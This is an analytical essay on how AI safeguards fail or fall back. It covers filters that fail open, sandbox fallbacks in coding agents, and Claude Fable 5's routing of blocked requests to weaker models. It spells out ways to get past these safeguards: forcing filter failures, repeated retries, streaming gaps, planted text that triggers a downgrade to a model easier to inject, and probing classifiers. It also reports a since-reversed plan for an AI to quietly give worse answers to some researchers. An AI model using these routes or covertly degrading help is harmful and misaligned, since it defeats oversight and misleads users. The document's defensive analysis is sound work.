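The service also has to decide what to do with a suspicious request. Shafran and colleagues suggest rejecting it or sending it to the weak model. Sending it to the weak model makes sense if the attacker wants the expensive one, but it completes the attack if the attacker wants the less protected one. If the service sends suspicious requests to the strong model instead, an attacker who wants to raise its costs only has to look suspicious. Rejection avoids both problems but also turns away harmless requests that look suspicious.

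### No trusted statement of what a request needs

The signed DS record lets a resolver determine that a reply should be signed, even if an attacker tampers with it. A router has no such record against which to check its estimate of the protection a request needs. If requests carried a label stating that need, a user who wanted to avoid the safeguards would write a false one.

The vulnerable resolvers of 2021 also relied on data the attacker could write, the algorithm number in the reply. Developers could fix them because a better source, the DS record, already existed, but a router that infers what a request needs from the request's text has no such alternative.

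The provider knows which account sent a request and which product it came through, regardless of how the request is worded. A service for schools can therefore apply strict filters to every request from a pupil's account, whichever model answers. But some part of the service still has to judge, largely from the text, whether a chemistry question is homework or a step towards a weapon.

### The same protection on every route

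The other remedy is to keep the router's occasional mistakes from compromising security. The provider defines the required protection separately from the route and allows a model to answer only if its route meets that requirement. The router can still choose among the routes that meet it based on cost and speed.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests. Its large model would answer 10% of them and its small model 76%, roughly as in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' tests. A filter stops 90% of harmful requests before they reach either model. For simplicity, suppose the filter and the models make mistakes independently.

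| Safeguards | Harmful replies if all requests go to the large model | Harmful replies if an attacker sends them all to the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only in front of the large model | 10 | 760 |
| Same filter in front of both | 10 | 76 |
| Same filter in front of both, and a small model that refuses as often as the large one | 10 | 10 |

With the first arrangement, an attacker who fools the router gets 76 times as many harmful replies. With the last, even an attacker who controls the router completely gains nothing, because they still have to get past the filter and the model's refusals, as they would on the normal route.

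In the middle row, the two routes have the same filter but unequal protection, because the large model is better at refusing harmful requests. The provider therefore has to measure each route as a whole. If it can't improve the small model's refusals, it could use a stricter filter on that route, but the filter would have to stop about 98.7% of harmful requests to bring the number down to 10. In practice, the filter and the model may well miss the same cleverly disguised requests, so the provider has to test them together. OpenAI describes the safeguards on GPT-5.6 as protections trained into the model plus real-time checks and monitoring, but it lists these for the whole family, which doesn't establish that Luna refuses as reliably as the larger Sol.

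Filtering every route costs money on each request, including the simple ones that the router sends to a cheap model to save money. A filter that costs a tenth of a cent adds 5% to the price of a two-cent reply but doubles the price of a reply that costs a tenth of a cent. The filter also adds delay, and its false alarms affect users on every route. Training a small model to refuse more can make it refuse harmless requests too.

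Testing is another expense, because a service with 28 models has to check 28 routes, and check them again when it changes a model or a filter. The provider may have to retire models that cannot meet the requirement at a reasonable price. A model too weak to help with a particular misuse may need less protection against it, but the provider has to test the model to establish that, and cannot infer it from the model's low price.

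Protecting every model equally does not stop the other two attacks. An honest user whose request goes to a weaker model may still get a wrong answer, so the service should also report which model replied. To control costs, an operator can limit how much each user may spend on the strong model. Shafran and colleagues propose a similar measure, a threshold adjusted to each user's history, but note that an attacker could get around it by opening new accounts.

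## Content filters and sandboxes that fail to run

Putting the same filter in front of every model limits what an attacker gains by steering a router, but only while the filter runs. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* stated that if the filter on the Azure OpenAI service was down or too slow, a request would "still complete without content filtering". Businesses use this service to build OpenAI's models into their own products, so a fault at Microsoft could send unchecked text to another company's customers.

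### Azure's unfiltered replies

Azure runs each prompt and reply through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a prompt exceeds the customer's severity limit, the customer's software gets an error. If a reply exceeds it, Azure withholds the text and marks the response as filtered.

When the filter doesn't run, the response still has the status code for success (200) and contains the full text. The only sign that the filter didn't run is an extra field with the message "The contents are not filtered". A program that doesn't check for this field will show the text to its users as if the filter had passed it.

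When a content filter fails to run, Azure fails open by returning the unfiltered reply with a warning. A developer who wants to fail closed has to write code that checks for the warning and discards the reply. TLS 1.3 also relies on the client to act on a warning in the server's reply, but that standard requires every browser to do so, while Microsoft only lists the check among its best practices. Customers normally need Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off, but anyone can keep the unfiltered reply when a filter fails.

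Microsoft described the same rule in November 2025, and its *Content filtering overview* still had it in April 2026. The older example put the error in a field named content_filter_result, while the newer one puts it in content_filter_results. A developer on Microsoft's community site could not understand why their list of forbidden Chinese words blocked prompts but not replies. The response they posted contained both fields, with the error in the first and nothing in the second, so a program written from the newer example would have missed the error.

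Microsoft's overview of AI guardrails, as published in June 2026, covers the same kinds of filter but gives no rule for when one fails. It does describe how a set of filters that a developer assigns to an AI agent completely replaces the set on the underlying model. An agent with looser filters than its model therefore loses some protection, and no error appears because nothing has failed.

### Gateways that offer both policies

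A gateway is software that sits between a company's applications and the AI models they use. It can pass requests to several providers and apply the company's filters, which vendors usually call guardrails. Since these filters often run on another company's servers, the gateway needs a rule for what to do when those servers don't respond.

In November 2025, TrueFoundry's gateway let requests through by default if a filter timed out or returned an error. In 2026, TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* listed three policies.

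| Policy | The filter finds a violation | The filter fails |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Block | Block |
| Enforce But Ignore On Error | Block | Let through |
| Audit | Let through and log | Let through |

TrueFoundry suggests starting with Audit, moving to the middle policy once the filters seem accurate, and using Enforce where a customer needs strict compliance. It calls the middle policy "the safest default" because an outage at the filter's provider won't take down the customer's application. "Safest" here refers to availability, but Enforce is safer for a company whose main worry is harmful text.

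API7 has changed its AISIX gateway to fail closed by default. According to its documentation, *Guardrail Behavior*, the fail_open setting was on by default until version 0.11.0. A filter with no explicit setting now blocks a request when it can't reach its server.

Another change to AISIX could have the opposite effect. In older versions, the fail_open setting had no effect on the built-in keyword and personal-data filters, because they don't depend on an outside server. Newer versions apply it to these filters when the gateway can't read a request. If an administrator had already turned the setting on, upgrading may let unreadable requests through.

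Even a filter that fails closed protects only the requests it is supposed to check. AISIX doesn't filter file uploads or downloads, whatever the administrator has configured, so text that a filter would block in a chat message passes through in a file. Its usage records don't show that the files went unchecked.

When an administrator attaches a filter to a model, AISIX applies it to requests that name that model. The filter doesn't run if a request names a group of models and the gateway picks that model from the group, so the administrator has to attach the filter to the group as well.

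TrueFoundry's gateway has a similar gap for streaming, in which the user receives the reply piece by piece as the model writes it. The output filters need the complete text, so the gateway skips them whenever the application asks for a streamed reply. Enforce doesn't prevent this, because a filter that never starts can't return an error. Anyone who can send requests directly to the gateway can switch off output filtering by changing one word in the request.

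The two companies' gateways keep better records of failures than a field in the reply provides. TrueFoundry logs the result of each filter it runs. AISIX records why a filter let a request through unchecked, and its statistics distinguish a refusal caused by an outage from one caused by forbidden content. An operator can set an alert on either. But when AISIX refuses a request it could not check, it also includes a short code for the cause in the error it returns to the sender, who may be an attacker.

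### One million requests a day

Suppose a service handles one million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Suppose also that its filter fails to run on 0.1% of requests and blocks every harmful request it checks. The last column of the table shows what happens if an attacker can make the filter fail on half of the harmful requests.

| Policy | Unfiltered requests | Refused because the filter failed | Harmful requests let through | Harmful requests let through under attack |
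|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Enforce But Ignore On Error | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Audit | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If failures are random, the middle policy lets through one harmful request every ten days, while Enforce blocks about 1,000 harmless requests every day. Many operators would choose to fail open given these numbers.

With the attacker, the middle policy lets through 50 harmful requests a day, 500 times as many as without. Yet the filter's overall failure rate rises only from 0.100% to about 0.105%, because the attacker adds just 50 failures among a million requests. An operator who watches only the average would probably not notice, since it mostly reflects ordinary requests and the attacker chooses unusual ones.

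An attacker has several possible ways to raise the failure rate. Azure's rule applies to any filter that can't finish in time, so an input that slows the filter might be enough, although Microsoft's documentation doesn't identify any. AISIX counts a request it can't read as a failed check, so if fail_open is on, a sender could look for a format that the model's provider can read but the gateway can't. Long replies are another possibility. AISIX holds back up to 262,144 bytes of a streamed reply for checking and by default blocks anything longer. An operator can choose to release the excess unchecked, in which case AISIX doesn't record that a check was missed.

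The attacker can also keep retrying. If the filter fails on a share p of attempts, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.5 of getting past the filter, ten attempts have a 99.9% chance of at least one success. Even without any trick, at the ordinary rate of p = 0.001, someone who sends the same harmful request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it past the filter at least once. A provider can make this harder by suspending accounts that keep sending requests the filter blocks.

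The average also doesn't show how failures cluster. A filter that works 99.9% of the time might be down for about 90 seconds every day, or for nearly nine hours once a year. In the second case, a service that fails open answers about 365,000 requests without a filter, and anyone who notices has hours to exploit the outage. A service that fails closed is unavailable for those nine hours.

### When a coding agent's sandbox cannot start

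A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. A sandbox is a boundary in the operating system that limits which files those commands can change and which network addresses they can reach. It reduces the damage if the model makes a mistake or follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or someone else's code.

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, has a sandbox that is off by default, according to its October 2026 documentation. If a user turns the sandbox on but it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. This can happen on a Linux computer that lacks bubblewrap, the program that creates the sandbox.

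With the setting failIfUnavailable, Claude Code exits at startup instead of using this fallback. Companies can apply the setting to all their developers, but the sandbox does not run directly on Windows. Under this setting, Windows users could use Claude Code only by running it in a Linux environment or a container.

OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. They can normally change files only in the current project and temporary folders, and they have no network access. On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap for this. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, if bubblewrap is missing, Codex switches to its bundled helper program and warns the user at startup. This fallback is harmless because the helper maintains the same boundary. If the helper can't create the sandbox either, Codex warns about that too.

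Codex is stricter than Claude Code when no sandbox is possible. On WSL1, an old way to run Linux programs on Windows, commands that needed the sandbox used to fail with an obscure error. In April, OpenAI (2026) changed Codex to stop them earlier with a clear message. On Windows itself, Codex rejects file restrictions that its sandbox can't enforce, rather than applying weaker ones.

A person can still choose to go without the sandbox. Some containers block system features that the sandbox needs, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises users in that case to rely on the container for isolation and run Codex in danger-full-access mode. The agent then runs without its own sandbox, as it does after Claude Code's automatic fallback, but the user has knowingly chosen this. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could still steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex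 login.

### Who approves a command outside the sandbox

A working sandbox also blocks some legitimate commands, because certain tools don't run inside it. Both agents can then ask to run the command outside the sandbox. An attacker might provoke this fallback, for instance with a project whose build instructions work only with full access.

In Claude Code, the approval depends on the user's permission mode.

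| Permission mode | Who decides on the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic approval of file edits only | The user, at a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed |
| Auto | A separate classifier |
| "Don't ask" | Nobody, because Claude Code refuses the retry |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody, because Claude Code runs the command |

Permissions the user granted earlier can bypass the prompt. For example, a user may have allowed all commands that start with curl, a program that transfers data over the network, to avoid repeated prompts. That permission also covers a retry outside the sandbox, where the list of permitted network addresses no longer applies.

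Setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false disables these retries. It does not affect startup, so a user who wants a hard stop in both cases also needs failIfUnavailable. Commands on the user's exception list still run outside the sandbox. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for editing files and reading web pages follow separate permission rules, and other programs that Claude Code starts, such as local tool servers, run with the user's full access.

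The fallback also depends on who can change these settings. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could re-enable retries that a user had disabled, so a stranger's code could bring back the weaker option. The user's refusal now takes precedence. If a company disables retries centrally, Claude Code also ignores other project settings that would loosen the sandbox.

Codex sends approval requests to the user by default. If the user sets the approval policy to "never", Codex doesn't ask and has to work within the sandbox's limits. Administrators can forbid the full-access mode, as OpenAI does for its own staff. OpenAI's configuration still includes a feature called Auto-review, which lets individual commands run outside the sandbox if a second AI agent approves them.

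Auto-review fails closed. If the reviewing agent crashes, times out, or gives an answer that Codex can't interpret, the command doesn't run. After a timeout, Codex tells the main agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the command unsafe. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex also ends the main agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewer on artificial examples. It stopped 99.3% of those with hidden instructions to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.3% of those in which the agent overstepped the user's wishes with no attacker involved.

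The limit on attempts makes the first figure more useful. If each malicious command had an independent 0.7% chance of approval, the chance of at least one being approved would be about 2% in three attempts and about 50% in 100. But the limit applies only within one turn, so hidden instructions that stay in a project could cause new attempts in later turns. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

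### The case for letting requests through

A service that fails closed refuses more requests as it adds checks. If a request must pass five filters that each fail independently 0.1% of the time, the service refuses about 0.5% of requests because of faults, or 5,000 a day in the earlier example. Some of the affected users may badly need an answer, such as someone translating for a patient in an emergency. An unfiltered reply also has some protection, because the model's training still makes it refuse some harmful requests.

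People may also respond to refusals by removing the protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that frequent approval requests led Codex users to switch to full-access mode or allow very broad exceptions. A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command that starts with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program outside the sandbox. Others approved commands without understanding them. Operators might likewise switch off a filter that keeps failing, as resolver operators did with validation during the .de outage.

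False alarms add to the pressure. A filter for violent content kept blocking an agent that JDA (2026), a developer on Microsoft's support forum, had built for professional use. Rewriting the agent's instructions in clinical language helped only partly, because the agent's search results still set off the filter.

JDA describes no attack, but an attacker could use the same effect. Anyone who writes on a page that an agent might read can include a passage that makes the filter refuse. For example, a reviewer's rival could add violent comments below their critical product review so that shopping agents can't process the page.

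Coding tools and other agents often resend the whole conversation with every request, and *Guardrail Behavior* explains that AISIX checks all of it by default. One old message that matches a rule therefore blocks every later request in the session, even if the new messages are harmless. An administrator can limit the check to the latest turn, but AISIX still sends the older messages to the model, so anything harmful that the filter missed the first time is sent again without being rechecked.

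An attacker can stop a fail-closed service by overloading its filter, much as KeyTrap overloaded resolvers with validation work. If many applications use the same filtering company and all fail closed, an attack on that company takes them all offline.

Failing open keeps the applications running when an attacker overloads the filter, but it also lets attackers get harmful requests through by overloading it. It doesn't help JDA's agent or the blocked session, because in both cases the filter is working and has detected what it was configured to detect. Those cases need a more accurate filter or a narrower rule about what it checks.

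### Ways to refuse fewer requests

A service can keep a second filter for when the first fails. If the second also fails on 0.1% of requests, and the failures are independent, both fail on about one request a day in the example. The service can refuse that request with almost no disruption. AISIX's keyword filter suits this role because it runs inside the gateway and keeps working when an outside filtering company has an outage.

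Filters are less likely to fail independently when an attacker is causing the failures. If the gateway can't read a request, every filter behind it fails, including the built-in ones. The backup filter may also be weaker than the first, in which case forcing the first to fail is a downgrade attack. If the backup catches 80% of harmful requests, the attacker in the example gets 10 through instead of 50. When the first filter fails, a provider should therefore refuse the request unless the backup alone provides the required protection.

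When a filter fails, a service can also avoid refusing by delaying the reply while it tries the filter again. By default, Microsoft collects a streamed reply in chunks and releases each chunk only after checking it, which makes the reply less smooth but leaves time for a retry. Customers can instead choose asynchronous filtering, which releases text immediately while the filters run, so users may read something harmful before a filter reacts.

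Suppose 900 of the 1,000 daily failures are brief and a second try succeeds. A strict service that retries then refuses only 100 requests, and 900 people wait a little longer. An attacker's request that always overloads the filter will fail on every try, so the service still refuses it. The number of tries needs a limit, as it does for a resolver. Jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as summaries prepared overnight, can wait until the filter is back.

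The service can also limit strict refusal to actions that could do serious damage, as Codex does. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. If the reviewer had been down, Codex would have had to stop only the 720 actions that needed approval, or 7.2% of the total. Safety then depends on the sandbox, because the reviewer doesn't check actions inside it, and a command there can still delete the user's work.

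A chat service can't separate risky requests from harmless ones so easily, because the filter that would separate them has failed. It can still go by the account or the tool the model is trying to use. TrueFoundry's customers can attach filters to particular users, models and tools, so a company could use Enforce for a tool that deletes database records and a more lenient policy for ordinary questions. But neither the account nor the tool shows whether a question is about making a weapon, so a service whose models could give useful help with making one still has to refuse requests when no adequate filter is running.

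## Claude Fable 5 and fallback used as a safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a fallback that happens because a check has worked, unlike most fallbacks, which respond to a failure. Classifiers examine every request to the model, and when they block one, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line can answer it. Anthropic deliberately gives up quality because a weaker model is less help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

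A user who forces this fallback gets a weaker model, but an attacker who forces it on someone else may gain more, because the weaker model can also be easier to manipulate.

### What the classifiers block

Anthropic offers the same trained model in two versions. Fable 5 is open to everyone and has the full set of classifiers. Mythos 5 omits some of them and goes only to vetted organizations, such as companies that defend critical software. According to the launch announcement from Anthropic, the classifiers hand a request to Opus 4.8 in three areas:

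- **Cybersecurity.** This includes writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and the other steps of an attack.
- **Biology and chemistry.** At launch the classifiers blocked most requests in these fields, including harmless ones.
- **Distillation.** Some developers collect a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

Anthropic also had a safeguard against help with building frontier AI models, which it hid from users for the first two days.

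Anthropic preferred fallback to refusal because it expected users to find an answer from Opus far more useful than no answer. It set the classifiers cautiously and accepted false alarms so that it could release the model sooner. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards finding one in a short test.

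Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage check for hacking in conversations with Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September. A probe, a small detector that examines the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything that seems related to hacking to a separate language model. The two results together determine whether to block the conversation. The second check, which takes more compute, therefore runs on only part of the traffic.

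Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objects that a session can be one short chat or an eight-hour autonomous job. Suppose a typical chat has five requests and 5% of chats trigger a fallback. If every request carried the same independent risk, a job with 200 requests would have an 87% chance of at least one fallback. Requests within a job tend to be similar, so the real risk depends mostly on the subject. A long security job would almost certainly trigger the classifiers, while a long accounting job might never do so.

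Anthropic suspended both models on June 12 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The models returned by July 1. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak that prompted the directive in over 99% of cases.

By November Anthropic had extended the design to smaller models. Its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, lists classifiers on Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It names four categories of block (cyber, biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning) and includes a fifth for other harms.

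### When the API falls back

When a classifier blocks a developer's API request, the API returns a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with the category. Developers can have the API retry blocked requests on another model within the same call, either by naming up to three models or by leaving the choice to Anthropic.

| Event | What the API does |
|---|---|
| A classifier blocks the request | Tries the fallback model, if the developer has asked for one |
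| The requested model is overloaded or has an error, or the customer has reached a rate limit | Returns the error, with no fallback |
| The developer leaves the choice to Anthropic, which recommends no fallback for that category | Returns the refusal |
| The fallback model is overloaded or at its rate limit | Returns the refusal |
| Every fallback model also declines | Returns the last refusal |

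The rule about errors removes the easiest way to force a downgrade. In POODLE, an attacker only had to break connections. Flooding Fable 5 with traffic can cause errors for other customers, but it can't move their requests to Opus. To do that, the attacker has to get suspicious text into the input that the classifier checks.

The API also returns a refusal when the first model refuses and the fallback model is overloaded, so it fails closed. Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for the number of refusals they expect. An attacker who overloads that model can deprive people of answers, but can't push their requests to a third model that the developer never named.

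Developers can't name just any model. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* gives the permitted targets.

| Model requested | Permitted fallback models |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5 | Opus 5, Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | None |

The list keeps a developer from carelessly routing blocked requests to an old model with weak safeguards, but it does less to stop one who wants to get around it. That developer's program receives the refusal and can send the same text to any other model it can access, including another company's. Anthropic explains how to write such a retry for its own models. The list therefore limits what Anthropic's servers do automatically, and protection against a determined user depends on the safeguards of each model that user can reach.

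Every reply includes the name of the model that wrote it. If the API switched models, a marker in the reply also shows where one model's text ends and the other's begins. In June, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's guide, the marker included only the names of the two models. By November, it also included the category of the block. The model name is still only Anthropic's statement, so a customer who wants independent proof needs other methods.

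A developer who looks only for the marker can miss some fallbacks. For about an hour after a switch, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, to avoid a predictable repeat of the block. These replies have no marker because no model declined that turn, so the developer has to check the model's name on each reply.

Refusals are also easy to miss with software that watches for errors, because they have the same status code as a successful reply, as Azure's unfiltered replies did. In evaluations, a blocked task usually scores zero, so it looks like a task the model couldn't do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that the institute's testing tool records which model answered, and that testers can make it stop with an error whenever a model refuses.

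### Automatic switching in the apps

The API falls back only if a developer asks for it, but Anthropic's own apps fall back by default, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. When a classifier blocks a message, the app sends it to an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the reply with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If a user turns fallback off, a block pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves.

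Falling back by default makes sense in a chat, where a person sees the notice and can decide whether an answer from Opus is good enough. A program does nothing with a notice unless its developer has written code to handle it, so a refusal is the safer default there.

Coding agents are a harder case because there may be no one watching when the switch happens. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus 4.8 had done. Anthropic's launch system card (2026) also mentions interfaces that fell back automatically, with no way to turn this off.

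### What users gain by forcing a fallback

A user who makes a request sound like hacking gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which was already available to them. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers fired consistently, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8.

The classifiers restrict access to a lot of capability. With its safeguards off, the model underlying Claude Fable 5 wrote working exploits for known flaws in an older version of Firefox in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5.

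Opus may still agree to something that Fable itself would have refused. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's automated audit rated Fable 5.1 with fallback slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 without it. Opus was also less able to do harm than Fable. Anyone who wanted Opus's answer could have asked Opus directly, so the fallback gives a malicious user very little.

A partial answer might be worth more to an attacker. A classifier can fire halfway through a streamed reply, when the user already has the first half. If fallback is on, Opus continues from Fable's text, so the finished answer may be better than Opus could have written alone. Anthropic tells developers to discard incomplete output, but a malicious developer has no reason to comply. If the reply isn't streamed, the API leaves out the blocked part.

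Users can also divide the work between models themselves. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a working exploit from it alone. The company got four by adding a second, weaker model. To stop this, the classifiers would have to detect that a harmless-looking request is part of a harmful project.

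### What third parties gain

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web results, stored memories and data from connected services, so Anthropic warns that text the user didn't type can cause a block. Someone who controls a web page could add a passage about malware and force any Fable session that reads it to fall back to Opus 4.8.

In the apps, the conversation then stays on Opus. If the user switches back to Fable while the passage is still in the conversation, the same safeguards may trigger again. One planted passage could therefore keep a user from using the better model for the rest of a long task.

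Prompt injection may be a bigger problem than worse answers. In this attack, the page or file also contains hidden instructions for an agent, and some models resist them much better than others. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the fallback switched on, as customers use it. The table shows results without Anthropic's extra safeguards against prompt injection.

| Test | Requests or attempts that fell back | Successful attacks after a fallback | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 directly |
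|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of attacks from public competitions | 23% | 1 in 1,653 attempts | 4 in 5,471 attempts |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 in 369 requests |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | About 64% | All of the successes | 0 in 2,826 requests |
| Using a web browser | 16% | 21 | 8 |

The fallback made no difference in the benchmark, but every successful attack in the coding tests came through it. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of all attempts, which implies a success rate of nearly 90% for those that reached Opus 4.8. Across the 1,100 attempts in the browser test, the success rate was about 12% after a fallback and 0.9% without one.

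These comparisons probably overstate the difference between the models. The company Gray Swan trained the coding attackers on earlier Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, so both sets of attacks may work better against Opus 4.8 than against Fable. The classifiers also sent scenarios that looked like hacking to Opus, and those may have been easier to attack whichever model answered. A fairer test would send the same attacks to both models with the classifiers off.

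Even so, the coding results reflect what an attacker would meet in practice. As paddo puts it, the traffic that looks riskiest goes to the least robust model. The hidden instructions can look like hacking and cause the switch. An attacker who deliberately triggered the classifier might do even better, since the automated attackers had trained on earlier models and probably hadn't learned to trigger it.

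The same fallback can therefore maintain one protection and weaken another. Opus 4.8 is an acceptable substitute when a user wants help with a cyberattack, because it is less capable. But when a user's agent is reading a stranger's files, the model must also resist hidden instructions, and Opus 4.8 can fall short at that. A provider that checks its fallback only for misuse would miss this weakness.

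Anthropic's other safeguards reduce the danger a good deal. Its probes inspect what an agent reads for hidden instructions, and turning them on cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate to 12.8%. In the browser test, the probes and a second classifier that checks the agent's actions stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. On the older Fable 5, one attack got past both safeguards after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

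The choice of fallback model matters too. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in only 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's mid-sized line, when the model could think before answering. Sonnet 5 isn't a permitted fallback for Fable, but its result suggests a less capable model can still resist prompt injection well.

Users who let an agent handle private data can also turn automatic switching off. A planted passage then stops the agent, which is inconvenient but gives the attacker no weaker model to manipulate. API developers get this behaviour by leaving the fallback unset.

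### The safeguard that users could not see

According to the launch system card, Anthropic originally planned for Fable to keep answering requests about building frontier AI models, but less effectively, instead of refusing them or using a fallback. These requests included work such as designing the infrastructure that trains a model across many machines. The Hacker News discussion thread *System Card* quotes the card's original wording, which said the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

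The safeguard was meant to avoid speeding up other developers. In the revised system card, Anthropic explains that competitors might use Claude to build systems as risky as its own without adding comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but without enforcement, the developers most willing to break those terms would benefit most.

The secrecy caused an outcry. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) notes that Anthropic had buried the policy in the system card. A researcher with a legitimate project would have received poor code or bad advice, with no way to tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary mistake. They might have spent days on a failed experiment, and they couldn't have reported the false alarm because they wouldn't have known about it. Anyone else who got a bad answer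 about machine learning could also wonder whether it was intentional.

Hidden limits would also have misled evaluators who study AI risk. They want to know how well a model can help build its successors, and Fable was the only version outsiders could test freely. Their tests would have understated the model's ability to do this.

Anthropic reversed the policy on June 11, two days after launch. It apologized and told *Wired* that it had made "the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged hacking and biology requests already did, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic rewrote the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the top.

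Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. His objection is still reasonable, because Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger the classifier. The reversal also did not settle whether a company should limit the help it gives competitors on safety grounds when doing so also benefits its business.

### How much a notice helps someone probing the classifier

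Willison quotes the practical reason that Anthropic's account for developers gave for the original secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and cause very few false alarms, so Anthropic could release the model sooner.

If users are notified of a fallback, an attacker can learn from a single request whether a particular wording got past the classifier. The attacker can then change a few words and try again, or have another model write thousands of variations. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the answer whether the model was restricted, which is unreliable because even an unrestricted model sometimes gives bad answers.

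Hiding the safeguard slows down an attacker who is testing which wordings trigger it, but doesn't prevent the attack. Suppose the code the attacker requests fails a test 30% of the time normally and 60% of the time when the safeguard is active. About 20 tries per wording would distinguish the two cases fairly reliably. That is about 20 times as many requests as a visible safeguard would require, but the attacker can automate them. An honest user who gets one failed answer can tell almost nothing about whether the safeguard caused it.

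Secrecy therefore harms honest users more than it harms a patient attacker. It also works only while nobody knows about the safeguard, and Anthropic had described it in a public document. A system that relies on hiding a check becomes less safe once an attacker learns of it, whereas DNSSEC's rules are public and its security depends on keys that attackers don't have.

Notices have a drawback for honest users. If they let attackers test the boundary, the provider needs a wider safety margin around harmful requests, and more harmless requests fall inside it. People who would never have noticed a narrow, hidden safeguard may now see their requests sent to Opus.

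A provider can limit what a notice reveals. Anthropic names the broad category and gives a short explanation, so a biologist can see why the model changed. Publishing the classifier's exact score would help an attacker much more, because they could see whether each new wording moved the score closer to the threshold. Scores made the attacks on routers easier for the same reason.

Anthropic can also look for probing after the fact, because it keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Someone who sends a thousand versions of one blocked question is easier to spot in that record than from any single request. But a business that sends confidential material has to accept the longer storage, even if it never triggers a classifier.

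### False alarms and the change to the biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because harmless and dangerous work can look alike. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A malicious group could describe its work as this kind of research. The alternative was to delay the launch for weeks or months until Anthropic had a more precise classifier.

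The classifier learns from written rules about what to allow and block. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could ask Fable about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, now to Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

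The 85% reduction in fallbacks means users get Fable's answer more often, but it doesn't show how much protection the change gave up, since a classifier that never triggered would reduce fallbacks by 100%. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research (research that can be used for both good and harm). To weigh the change, an outsider would also want to know how many dangerous requests each version misses.

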